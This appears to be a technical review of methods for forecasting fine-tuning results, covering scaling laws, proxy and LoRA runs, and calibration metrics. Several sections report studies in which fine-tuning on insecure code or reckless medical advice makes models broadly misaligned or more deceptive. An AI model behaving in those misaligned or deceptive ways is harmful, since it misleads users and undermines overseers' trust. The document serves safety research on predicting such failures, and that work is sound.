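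Model size and the loss before fine-tuning were much worse predictors, with correlations between −0.49 and 0.36. The line's advantage was smaller when the aim was only to pick a good model. On translation, choosing the model with the lowest subset loss was almost exactly as good as using the line at every budget. On the instruction tasks, the two methods did about equally well down to 1/64 of the data, and the subset loss led to a poor choice only below that. The study also compared models by loss per token, which isn't strictly comparable when models split text into tokens differently.

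These savings apply to very large datasets. An eighth of a 5,000-example dataset is only 625 examples, and every point might fall in the pre-power phase, where the method is least accurate. Lin and colleagues noticed that almost all their models had left this phase once the test loss fell below 2.2. This threshold could be a useful check, but nobody knows why it should be 2.2 or whether it holds for newer models.

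### Later tests of fine-tuning scaling laws

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LENSLLM*, replace the constant $D_l$ with a quantity based on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example would change the model's output on another:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{F(\Theta, t) + D^\beta} + E, \qquad F(\Theta, t) = \left\lVert e^{-\eta\Theta t}\left(f_0(X) - y\right)\right\rVert^2$$

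Here $\Theta$ is the kernel, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $f_0(X) - y$ is the model's error before fine-tuning. $F$ is the error that would remain after $t$ steps if the kernel stayed the same throughout training.

On 14 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, the new law's errors in predicting test loss were between 0.017 and 0.036, while the rectified law's were between 0.087 and 0.150. Yet the correlation between forecast and actual performance rose only from 0.75 to 0.78 on the instruction tasks, and by about 0.02 on the other two datasets. One possible reason is that the rectified law made similar errors for every model, and an error shared by all the candidates doesn't change their ranking. A developer who only wants to choose a model may gain little from the more complicated law. At its best trade-off between compute and accuracy, the method used between a ninth and a quarter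 of the compute needed to fine-tune every model on all the data.

The fitted constants can be unreliable even when the forecast is good. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) fits a power law to the errors of models trained on up to 5,000 labelled reviews, to decide what share of the labels to use for fine-tuning. Across repeated fits on resampled data, the individual constants varied a lot but the recommended share hardly changed. Different combinations of constants can produce nearly the same curve over the range that matters. A developer should therefore check how stable the forecast is, and not read much into a value of $\beta$ or $E$.

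After enough passes over the same examples, a model starts to overfit, and its loss on new examples rises. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws for models that search for relevant documents assume the model sees each example once, so they can't describe overfitting or predict the lowest loss the model will reach. The rectified law doesn't account for repetition either, because its only input is the number of examples. It can be used with repeated data only if the small and large runs both use a well-chosen number of passes.

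### Training a smaller model

Anugraha, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *ProxyLM*, forecast a large model's score from the scores of smaller models on the same task. The forecast for target model $M$ is

$$\hat y_M = g\left(y_{p_1}, \ldots, y_{p_N};\; \Phi;\; \Psi\right)$$

where $y_{p_1}$ to $y_{p_N}$ are the proxy models' scores, $\Phi$ describes the datasets and $\Psi$ describes the languages involved. The dataset descriptors include the number of training examples and how many words the training and test texts share. The language descriptors include how much two languages differ in grammar and sound. The function $g$ is a set of gradient-boosted trees trained on completed runs of the target model.

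The main test was translation to and from English by two models, with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives the average error on a 100-point translation score.

| Information given to the predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Datasets and languages only | 9.39 |
| Plus a 100-million-parameter model trained from scratch | 7.47 |
| Plus a fine-tuned 330-million-parameter model | 6.33 |
| Plus the target model's own score before fine-tuning | 5.25 |
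| Plus all the proxy models | 3.89 |

Three-quarters of the improvement came from testing the target model before fine-tuning, mainly because one of the two targets, NLLB, could already translate well. For the other, M2M100, fine-tuning the 330-million-parameter model was more informative, perhaps because its architecture is similar to M2M100's.

Anugraha and colleagues also forecast how well two 8-billion-parameter models, fine-tuned with LoRA, would recognise what a user wants in 51 languages. Predictions based only on the datasets and languages had an average error of 7.8 percentage points. Adding the score of a 360-million-parameter proxy model reduced the error to 5.8 points. A 135-million-parameter proxy reduced it to 6.4 points, and the largest proxy, with 560 million parameters, reduced it only to 6.6.

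The smallest proxy models were up to 37 times faster to train and test than the target. That figure excludes the completed runs of the target that the trees learn from, which in one version of the test made up 70% of all the results. The method makes most sense when a developer has already fine-tuned the target for many languages and wants to predict results for a few more. It may be easier to forecast which languages a model will do poorly on than which of two training recipes is better for the same language.

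*COSMOS* (2025) forecasts both the accuracy and the cost of ways to adapt a model. For in-context learning with retrieved examples, its accuracy forecasts on eight tasks were off by an average of 0.85 percentage points. Such forecasts can help a developer decide whether to fine-tune at all, because they estimate the score that fine-tuning has to beat. This result doesn't show that fine-tuning outcomes are equally predictable.

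Small models also need more careful tuning than large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. They tried different numbers of settings for each size and fitted a scaling law to the best results. They could see no scaling law with 4 or 16 settings, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256.

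Good settings were rarer for the smallest models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 95% chance of finding a good setting, a developer would need to try 37 random settings for the smaller model but only 10 for the larger one. A small model trained once with default settings may therefore do badly for reasons that won't affect the large model. These figures come from pre-training, and a fine-tuned model starts from much better weights, so the numbers may be quite different for fine-tuning.

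### Using LoRA to predict full-parameter fine-tuning

LoRA trains only a small number of weights, but it still needs about two-thirds as much arithmetic as full-parameter training. Full-parameter training has three parts that take about equal amounts of arithmetic: running the model forwards, working backwards through its activations, and calculating the change to each weight. LoRA avoids most of the third part. Its memory savings may matter more, because they may let a developer train the target model on hardware that couldn't hold the full-parameter run.

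Judging by the Thinking Machines results, a LoRA run can forecast performance on the intended task very well if the dataset isn't too large. A rough count may explain why even rank 1 was enough for reinforcement learning. At rank 1, LoRA trains 8,192 parameters for each 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, or about 1.6 million for a model with 200 such matrices. The earlier example of ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts each provided only about 320,000 bits of reward, so the adapter has about five parameters per bit. A supervised dataset of 100 million tokens could contain far more information than that adapter can hold, in which case the LoRA run would underestimate what full-parameter training can do.

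The LoRA run also needs a higher learning rate than full-parameter training. A developer who used the full-parameter rate for a LoRA trial might wrongly conclude that the model learns very little from the data.

*Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA improve with model size when models are trained to learn new facts. Validation loss fell in proportion to $T^{-0.249}$ with full-parameter fine-tuning and $T^{-0.250}$ with LoRA, where $T$ is the number of parameters, so doubling the model's size lowers the loss by about 16% with either method. If this holds more widely, a developer could measure the ratio between the two methods' losses on a small model and apply it to a larger one. But the full-parameter result comes from only four models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

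In the same experiment, larger models helped much less on harder tests. With full-parameter fine-tuning, doubling the model size lowered the loss by only about 5% on reworded questions about unfamiliar material and 7% on multiple-choice ones. Two methods that agree on validation loss may not agree on every test a developer cares about.

LoRA is least reliable as a proxy for predicting side effects. In the cat experiment, a rank-1 LoRA run produced a much larger effect than full-parameter training did. A developer who plans to use full-parameter fine-tuning can therefore use LoRA to check whether the data teach the task, but should be much more cautious about using it to check for unwanted traits. Lin and colleagues also didn't test their scaling law with LoRA, so a developer who combines the two is assuming that the law still holds.

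### Why small runs rank datasets wrongly

Developers often train a small model on each of several datasets and choose the dataset that gives the best result. They usually keep the training settings the same to make the comparison fair. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that using the same settings can favour the wrong dataset. Its evidence comes entirely from pre-training.

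In one experiment, a 125-million-parameter model was trained separately on a standard web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. The standard dataset gave better validation loss and benchmark results at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version was better on both at a slightly higher rate.

A single training step is enough to see how this can happen. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\nabla\ell$ the gradient of the training loss and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the validation loss. The step changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell$. Expanding the validation loss to second order gives

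$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\,\underbrace{\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell}_{g} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\underbrace{\nabla\ell^\top H\,\nabla\ell}_{h}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The first term rewards a dataset whose gradient points in a direction that also lowers the validation loss. The alignment $g$ measures this. The second term is a penalty for overshooting, and depends on how sharply the validation loss curves in that direction ($h$). Doubling the learning rate doubles the benefit but quadruples the penalty.

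Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 40, while dataset B has an alignment of 0.8 and a curvature of 10. The changes in validation loss are

$$\Delta_A = -1.0\,\eta + 20\,\eta^2, \qquad \Delta_B = -0.8\,\eta + 5\,\eta^2$$

A and B lower the loss by the same amount when $0.2\,\eta = 15\,\eta^2$, or $\eta \approx 0.013$. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0080 and B by 0.0075, so A looks better. At 0.02, A lowers it by 0.012 and B by 0.014, so B looks better.

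Wang's team argue that developers should care about how well each dataset performs with settings tuned for it, because that is how they will train the final model. Tuning every small run would take a lot of compute, so the team suggest training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual and ranking the datasets by validation loss. The small models will learn less than they could, so their loss no longer predicts the large model's loss, but the ranking may still be right.

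The test covered 23 pre-training recipes that differed in their sources, quality filters and removal of repeated text. The larger models had up to 1 billion parameters, and the team tuned their settings separately for each recipe. At standard learning rates, the small models' rankings of the recipes had Spearman correlations below 0.75 with the tuned large models' rankings. At rates below 0.0001, the correlations were above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model. Between a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correlation rose above 0.95 at a much lower learning rate than standard. The paper's text gives that rate as 0.00001, but a figure gives it as 0.000001.

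When a developer could try only the small model's top few recipes at full size, training the small model at a standard learning rate could lead to a final validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe's. The tiny learning rate made this gap much smaller.

The one-step expansion explains why the order can flip, but not why the order at a tiny learning rate should be the right one. In the example, A lowers the loss by 0.0125 at its best learning rate of 0.025, and B lowers it by 0.032 at its best rate of 0.08. B is better when both are tuned, yet A ranks first at a tiny rate. In general, datasets rank by $g$ at a tiny rate and by $g^2/2h$ when a single step is tuned. The case for the tiny rate therefore depends on the experiments and on a proof for a much simpler kind of model, which shows that sufficiently wide models trained at small learning rates rank two datasets in the same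 order as an infinitely wide model would.

It's unclear whether the method would work for fine-tuning. The pre-training runs used each example once and started from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, may repeat the data and already tends to use low learning rates, so a rate 100 times lower might barely change the model. The warning probably applies to fine-tuning too, because nothing in the expansion is specific to pre-training. A developer can test the ranking from the small runs by repeating them at a second learning rate, which takes little compute. If the ranking changes, it isn't a reliable guide to the large model.

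### Behaviours that small models may not show

Small models may all score near zero on a hard benchmark, so there is no trend to extend to larger models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving the models varying amounts of help. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score near zero without any, so researchers can fit a formula to model size and help together, then set the help to zero to predict a larger model's score. Forecasts from a formula fitted only to the scores without help were too high.

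Hints make sense for questions with right answers, but their equivalent for misbehaviour is less clear. A prompt that nudges a small model towards harmful answers may cause the behaviour it is supposed to reveal.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is the largest study of how model size affects emergent misalignment. It used LoRA to fine-tune 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. The models completed 240 sentences, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust, and a language model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 10. The size of the effect is how much lower the insecure-code model scored than the secure-code model. The table shows every model with a statistically significant effect in at least one of two runs, with significant results marked by an asterisk.

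| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only two of the 12 models were significantly misaligned in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Testing this dataset on an 8-billion-parameter model would not have revealed the misalignment. With GPT-4o included, at an estimated 200 billion parameters, model size had a correlation of 0.67 with the size of the effect.

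The evidence for a threshold at 200 billion parameters is weaker than the count of two suggests. Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had larger average effects than Qwen3-235B (1.5 and 1.8, compared with 1.1), but the experimenters classed them as inconsistent because one run of each wasn't significant. The correlation depends heavily on the few largest models. The experimenters also used a rule of thumb to choose a different learning rate for each model, so learning rate could explain some of the apparent effect of size. Models that were better aligned before fine-tuning also tended to lose more alignment, and a small proxy model may differ from its target in initial alignment as well as size.

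### Why other studies find the effect in small models

Several experiments described earlier found strong emergent misalignment in much smaller models, such as OLMo 3 7B and Ministral-3-14B. These results don't necessarily conflict with the study of 12 models, because the methods differ.

The training data seem to matter most. When the same experimenters fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, though the effect still grew with model size (correlation 0.90). They also cite Chua and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data but never after training on insecure code. A size threshold found with one dataset may therefore not apply to another.

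Training on reckless medical advice may produce more misalignment than training on insecure code partly because the medical advice resembles the test. Many of the test's 240 sentences concern harm and safety, which reckless medical advice teaches the model to disregard and which have little to do with insecure code. Some of what the test counts as broad misalignment after medical training could therefore be the trained behaviour itself.

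The comparison point also differs. Suppose a model scores 8.5 before fine-tuning, 7.7 after training on secure code and 7.4 after training on insecure code. The insecure-code model scores 1.1 points lower than the original model but only 0.3 lower than the secure-code model. Comparing it with the secure-code model better isolates the effect of the security flaws. But a developer who wants to know how the finished model will behave needs the full 1.1-point drop, including the part that any fine-tuning on code would have caused.

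The choice of questions also affects the measured rate of misalignment. In the original experiment, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Studies that use the eight questions will tend to report higher rates than studies with a broader test, whatever the size of the model.

These differences suggest choosing a proxy model from the same family as the target and using the planned data and test questions. A positive result on a small model is worth taking seriously, and Chen and colleagues found that results from weaker models improved forecasts for stronger ones. A negative result is much weaker evidence, though it would be more convincing if the same small model had become misaligned when trained on other data known to cause misalignment.

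### Misbehaviour that appears late in training

A run on the full-size model can also miss emergent misalignment if it stops too early. The study of 12 models tested checkpoints saved throughout training. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task in one run and 100% in the other, and neither run showed significant misalignment yet.

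Task score and misalignment can therefore need different forecasts. The score had almost stopped changing by step 8, so its later values were easy to predict, but a forecast that extended the flat misalignment curve would have been badly wrong. Because misalignment rose later, stopping early can help prevent it, and doing so kept at least 90% of the task performance in five of the seven runs.

With the medical data, misalignment appeared earlier, after models had learned an average of 39% of the task, and the experimenters never found a checkpoint that had learned 90% without misalignment. False answers on TruthfulQA, a related change, increased in 13 runs on insecure code, nearly twice as many as showed misalignment. Some of those 13 runs used models with 8 billion parameters. In one Llama-3.1-70B run, false answers increased before the model had learned any of the task.

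A learning rate that makes a small run more reliable for one purpose can make it less reliable for another. Wang's method trains at a tiny rate to rank datasets by validation loss. But a low learning rate can prevent emergent misalignment, as it largely did for GPT-4o. A developer who ranked datasets at a tiny rate and tested the same models for misbehaviour could easily conclude that a harmful dataset was safe. Tests for misbehaviour need models trained with the learning rate and number of steps planned for the full run, or as close to them as the budget allows.

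Later stages of training can reverse an early result. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with different amounts of discussion about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI systems raised the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on questions related to those documents. But after the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the model pre-trained with the extra documents made fewer misaligned choices than the model pre-trained without them. Testing only the pre-trained models would therefore have given the wrong sign for the final effect.

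A larger effect lasted through the later training. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the rate from 45% to 9% before that training. Afterwards it was still 9%, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, when both had a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of pre-training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could test this kind of data without repeating the whole run. The experiments used only one model size, but they suggest that a 36-point difference in an intermediate model is more likely to last than a difference of a few points, which seems a poor basis for forecasting the finished model.

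## Testing accuracy and calibration against completed runs

A developer can test a forecasting method by applying it to completed runs and comparing the forecasts with the results. They first need to decide exactly which outcome to forecast, measure how much it varies by chance, and keep near-copies of the test runs out of the forecaster's training data. Mistakes in these steps can matter more than the choice of forecaster.

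### Fixing the outcome

Almost any fine-tuning changes a model's answers a little, so a question such as "will the model become more sycophantic?" has no definite answer until the developer decides how large a change counts. In AlignmentForecastBench, Chen and colleagues count a failure as emerged only if the rise in misaligned answers is both statistically significant and larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause.

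Significance alone isn't enough, because with 200 questions per failure mode an increase of half a percentage point can be significant, and a change that small hardly matters in practice. To set a higher bar, the team fine-tuned each model on the benchmark's six harmless datasets. The threshold is

$$\tau = m + Ks$$

where $m$ is the average change across the six harmless runs and $s$ measures how much those changes vary (their standard deviation). The team chose the multiplier $K$ separately for each model, as the smallest value that kept false alarms at or below 5% on harmless runs left out of the calculation.

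Suppose the six harmless runs raise the rate of misaligned answers by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 points. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so with $K = 3$ the threshold is 0.72 points. An increase of 0.6 points would not count, even if it were statistically significant.

The team estimated that sampling the models' answers again would change about 2% of all labels and about 6% of the positive ones. This estimate covers only the randomness in the answers, and repeating the training could change more labels.

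The developer also has to decide which misbehaviour to forecast. The field's usual eight questions give a single rate of misaligned answers. Across Domingues and colleagues' 104 model-dataset combinations, this rate correlated strongly (0.84) with the average change in eight separate behaviours, but was much less useful for identifying which behaviours had changed.

Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with matching headline rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst attainable. Deception was the behaviour that most often differed this much. A forecaster could therefore predict the headline rate perfectly and still tell the developer little about whether the model would become deceptive. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the team trained each combination only once.

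A developer who cares about deception should make deception the outcome to predict, and should write down the test questions, the judge and the scoring threshold before seeing any results. As further precautions, Domingues's team leave out test questions on the subject of the training data, so that they don't count the trained behaviour as a side effect, and flag any model whose misbehaviour rises while its general capability falls by more than 5 points.

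### Seed noise and the best possible accuracy

Two runs with the same data and settings can end with different scores because the random seed affects things such as the order of the examples. A forecast made before training can't normally predict this difference, so even the best possible forecaster will sometimes be wrong about which run will score higher.

If the expected scores of two runs differ by $\delta$, and each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. When the noise follows a bell curve, a forecaster who knows both expected scores exactly picks the winner with probability

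$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. With a difference of 1 point and a seed deviation of 1 point, this is $\Phi(0.71)$, or 76%. The table shows the limit for other differences, and how it rises if the developer trains each candidate four times and compares the averages.

| Expected difference, in seed deviations | One run each | Average of four runs each |
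|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 76% |
| 1 | 76% | 92% |
| 2 | 92% | over 99% |

A pairwise accuracy of 70% would be close to the best possible on pairs that differ by one standard deviation of seed noise, but poor on pairs that differ by three. Without an estimate of that noise, the developer can't tell whether a better forecaster would help.

Repeating one run five times gives an estimate of the seed deviation that is typically off by about a third. It is more useful to repeat ten different completed runs once each, with a new seed. If the noise is similar across runs, the ten differences between the original runs and their repeats estimate the seed deviation as well as repeating a single run ten times, and they cover more varied data and settings. The seed deviation is the square root of half the average squared difference.

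Seed noise is sometimes too small to affect which run is better. In one of Zhao and colleagues' controlled experiments, the final losses of runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 0.006. Language models judged the effect of the code change correctly in all 36 pairs, and that change raised the loss by 0.116. If the noise there was similar, it would almost never have changed which run was better. A perfect score was possible in that test, but it would not be possible for runs whose scores are much closer together.

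Test scores also vary with the choice of questions, and a published error bar may include only this variation. The intervals in Domingues and colleagues' ranking of models are narrow, such as 0.213 to 0.225 for Gemma-3-12B. The team calculated them by resampling the test questions for a single trained model, so the score from a second training run could easily fall outside them.

### Choosing a less noisy test

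When several tests measure what the developer cares about, some will distinguish runs more reliably than others. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose two measurements for choosing between them. The signal is the difference between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average.

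For example, the candidate models might score between 40 and 44 on test A, where a model's score varies by 0.4 points from one checkpoint to the next. On test B they might score between 30 and 42, but scores vary by 3 points between checkpoints. The range on test B is three times as wide, but its signal-to-noise ratio is about 12/3 = 4, compared with 4/0.4 = 10 for test A.

The team tested the idea on models pre-trained on 25 different datasets. They measured how often small models, with 60 to 750 million parameters, ranked two datasets in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models. Across benchmarks, this ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

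Measuring noise across checkpoints requires no extra training. To test whether checkpoints can replace repeated runs, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints tended to vary more between the models within each set ($R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.86). That supports using checkpoints to compare the noise of different benchmarks, but a developer who needs the size of the seed deviation should still repeat some runs.

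Noise also limits how accurately a score can be forecast. The team used small models to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks, and the errors tended to be larger on tasks where the larger model's score varied more between checkpoints (correlation 0.65). If the score moves by 2 points from one checkpoint to the next, a forecast error of 1 point may be due to chance.

Heineman's team also suggest ways to improve an existing test. Averaging scores from several checkpoints made predictions more reliable, and so did removing the noisiest parts of a benchmark, even when fewer than half the questions remained. Another option is to replace accuracy with a continuous measure such as perplexity, but this changes the outcome being predicted, and an excellent forecast of perplexity may not be a good forecast of how many questions the model will answer correctly.

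All of this evidence comes from pre-training, and a short fine-tuning run may not have enough comparable checkpoints. The signal also depends on which candidates are compared, since a single very bad model can make a test look informative even if the test can't separate the plausible ones.

### Holding out related runs

A forecaster can do well on a test run because it was trained on a near-copy of that run. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect with NCPL, a predictor trained on the settings and early losses of past runs. NCPL's skill was 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the test run's sweep, but fell to 0.28 when the team removed them.

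That difference changes which method looks best. LC-PFN, a curve fitter trained only on artificial curves, had a skill of 0.62 on the benchmark's loss curves. NCPL with the related runs looks better than LC-PFN, but without them it looks much worse. On fine-tuning runs alone, NCPL without the related runs scored −0.04, slightly worse than repeating the last observed loss.

The test should withhold whatever the developer won't have when making the real forecast. If a developer has finished half a sweep and wants to forecast the other half, the forecaster will have related runs to learn from, so the higher figure may be the right one.

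| The next run will have | Test runs to withhold from training |
|---|---|
| New settings, familiar model and dataset | A random part of each sweep |
| A new dataset, familiar model | Every run on some datasets, including edited versions of them |
| A new model, familiar dataset | Every run of some models |
| A new model and a new dataset | Every run that involves either |

Some connections between runs are easy to miss. Runs that continue from the same checkpoint share part of their history, so Zhao's team kept them together on one side of the split. Labels can also connect runs. In AlignmentForecastBench, one of the six harmless datasets used to set the thresholds was also a test dataset. When Chen's team recalculated the thresholds without it, 8 of the 426 test labels changed, with almost no effect on the AUROC.

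The same rule applies to the runs a developer uses to choose between forecasters. Chen and colleagues' validation set contained new datasets but no new models. On it, the more flexible predictors, such as gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, reached AUROCs of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression. On the test set, which also had new and stronger models, logistic regression scored 0.79 and the flexible predictors 0.74 to 0.77. The team avoided choosing a flexible predictor by withholding one training model at a time and comparing how well each predictor did on the withheld model.

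Related runs also make the results look more certain than they are. Chen and colleagues report a best AUROC of 0.801, with an error bar from 0.774 to 0.827. They calculated the error bar by resampling the test questions as if they were independent, although many come from the same training run.

When the same team analysed 1,500 simulated conversations covering 15 failure modes, resampling whole failure modes instead of single conversations made the intervals 2.6 to 3.3 times wider. If the AUROC's error bar widened as much, it would run from roughly 0.72 to 0.88. A developer should therefore resample whole runs, or whole datasets if several runs share one.

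### The Brier score

Unlike AUROC, the Brier score depends on the probabilities themselves and not only on their order. For $N$ forecasts $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, it is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The score rewards honesty because a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% gets the best expected score by stating 30%.

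A Brier score means little without a comparison. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, but always forecasting the base rate $\bar y$ scores $\bar y(1 - \bar y)$, which is lower whenever the base rate isn't 50%. In AlignmentForecastBench, the failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions, or 22.3%, so always forecasting 22.3% would score 0.173. A developer wouldn't know this rate in advance, but the regression's training data had a similar rate of 24.6%, and always forecasting that would have scored 0.174.

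| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol given four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Inkling, prompted | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling trained on its own successful reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 |
| The overall base rate for every question | 0.500 | 0.173 |
| Inkling trained on outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| The base rate of each failure mode | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

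GPT-5.6 Sol ranks the questions almost as well as the regression does, but its probabilities are worse than assigning the same probability to every question. A developer could use its forecasts to decide which runs to inspect first, but shouldn't treat a forecast of 40% as a 40% risk.

Splitting the Brier score into parts shows how this can happen. Put all the forecasts with the same probability $f_k$ into a group of size $n_k$, and let $o_k$ be the share of that group in which the event happened. Then

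$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1 - \bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Miscalibration is how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Resolution is how well the forecaster separates risky runs from safe ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every forecaster tested on the same runs.

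In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 22 become misaligned. A forecaster gives 60 of the runs a 10% risk and the other 40 a 40% risk, and 6 of the first group and 16 of the second become misaligned, as forecast. Miscalibration is 0, resolution is 0.6 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.18² = 0.022, and uncertainty is 0.172, so the Brier score is 0.150. Another forecaster sorts the runs into the same two groups but gives them risks of 30% and 80%. The ranking and resolution are the same, but miscalibration is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.088, which raises the score to 0.238.

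Something similar probably explains most of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score. It may have scored poorly because Chen's team described the two-part rule to it but didn't give it each model's threshold, which takes six training runs to find. The regression learned from labels that already reflected the thresholds. The team didn't test how much the missing thresholds contributed.

The uncertainty term also makes it misleading to compare Brier scores between different sets of runs. When Chen's team counted only increases of at least 2 percentage points as failures, the regression's score improved from 0.134 to 0.118. But the stricter rule also lowered the base rate to 19%, so a constant forecast's score would have improved from 0.173 to 0.154. The regression's score was 23% better than the constant forecast's under both rules.

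### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram shows which forecast probabilities are too high or too low. The developer groups the forecasts into ranges, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of cases in each group in which the event happened against the group's average forecast. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. The forecaster overstates the risk where points fall below the diagonal and understates it where they fall above.

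The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert f_k - o_k \rvert$$

For the overstated forecasts in the example, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.28. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the regression had an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for frontier models prompted without the four signals.

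An ECE of 0.05 is about as good as this test can show. If the questions were independent and split into ten equal groups, even perfectly calibrated forecasts like these would have an ECE of around 0.04, because the observed shares in groups of 43 vary by chance. ECE also depends on the number of groups, so comparing forecasters is fair only if they all have the same number of questions and groups.

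A forecast with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful. Forecasting the base rate for every run gives an ECE of zero if the base rate is right, but it doesn't distinguish any run from any other. The Brier score accounts for this because it includes resolution.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated overall while making errors on individual models that cancel out. The regression has almost no information about the target model, but models respond very differently to the same data. Training on ordinary UltraChat conversations raised the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 1.3 points in GPT-4.1 and by at most 0.02 points in Qwen3.6-27B. A forecaster that gives both models nearly the same risk may underestimate the risk for one and overestimate it for the other. A developer who plans to train only one of them should check calibration on runs of that model.

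### Correcting the probabilities

If the forecasts are in a good order but the probabilities are wrong, completed runs can be enough to correct them. The usual method fits two constants, $a$ and $b$, to convert the stated probability $p$ into a corrected one, $q$:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The constant $a$ raises or lowers every forecast, and a $b$ below 1 makes them less extreme. For the forecaster who gave 30% and 80% when the true rates were 10% and 40%, the solution is $a = -1.52$ and $b = 0.80$. A later forecast of 50% would become 18%. As long as $b$ is positive, the order of the forecasts stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. The Brier score in the example improves from 0.238 to 0.150.

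This suggests that correction might make GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts nearly as good as the regression's. A developer who tries this should fit the two constants on one set of runs and measure the improvement on another, because a correction always looks good on the runs it was fitted to.

With few completed runs, even two constants may be too many to estimate reliably. If nine of 40 runs are positive, the base rate of 22% has a standard error of 6.5 points. It is then safer to fix $b$ at 1 and estimate only $a$, which corrects a general tendency to overstate or understate the risk.

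### Intervals for a forecast score

For a numerical outcome such as a test score, a forecaster can express uncertainty with an interval instead of a probability. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the actual result, so 90% intervals should have 90% coverage. Tea Leaves asks each forecaster for three values that the loss should fall below 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. The lowest and highest values form an 80% interval.

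A method can give useful central forecasts and still have bad intervals. Zhao and colleagues found that the 80% intervals from the curve fitter FT-PFN were too narrow on their runs. High coverage doesn't guarantee informative intervals either, because an interval from 0 to 100 always contains the test score. Among methods with adequate coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is the most useful.

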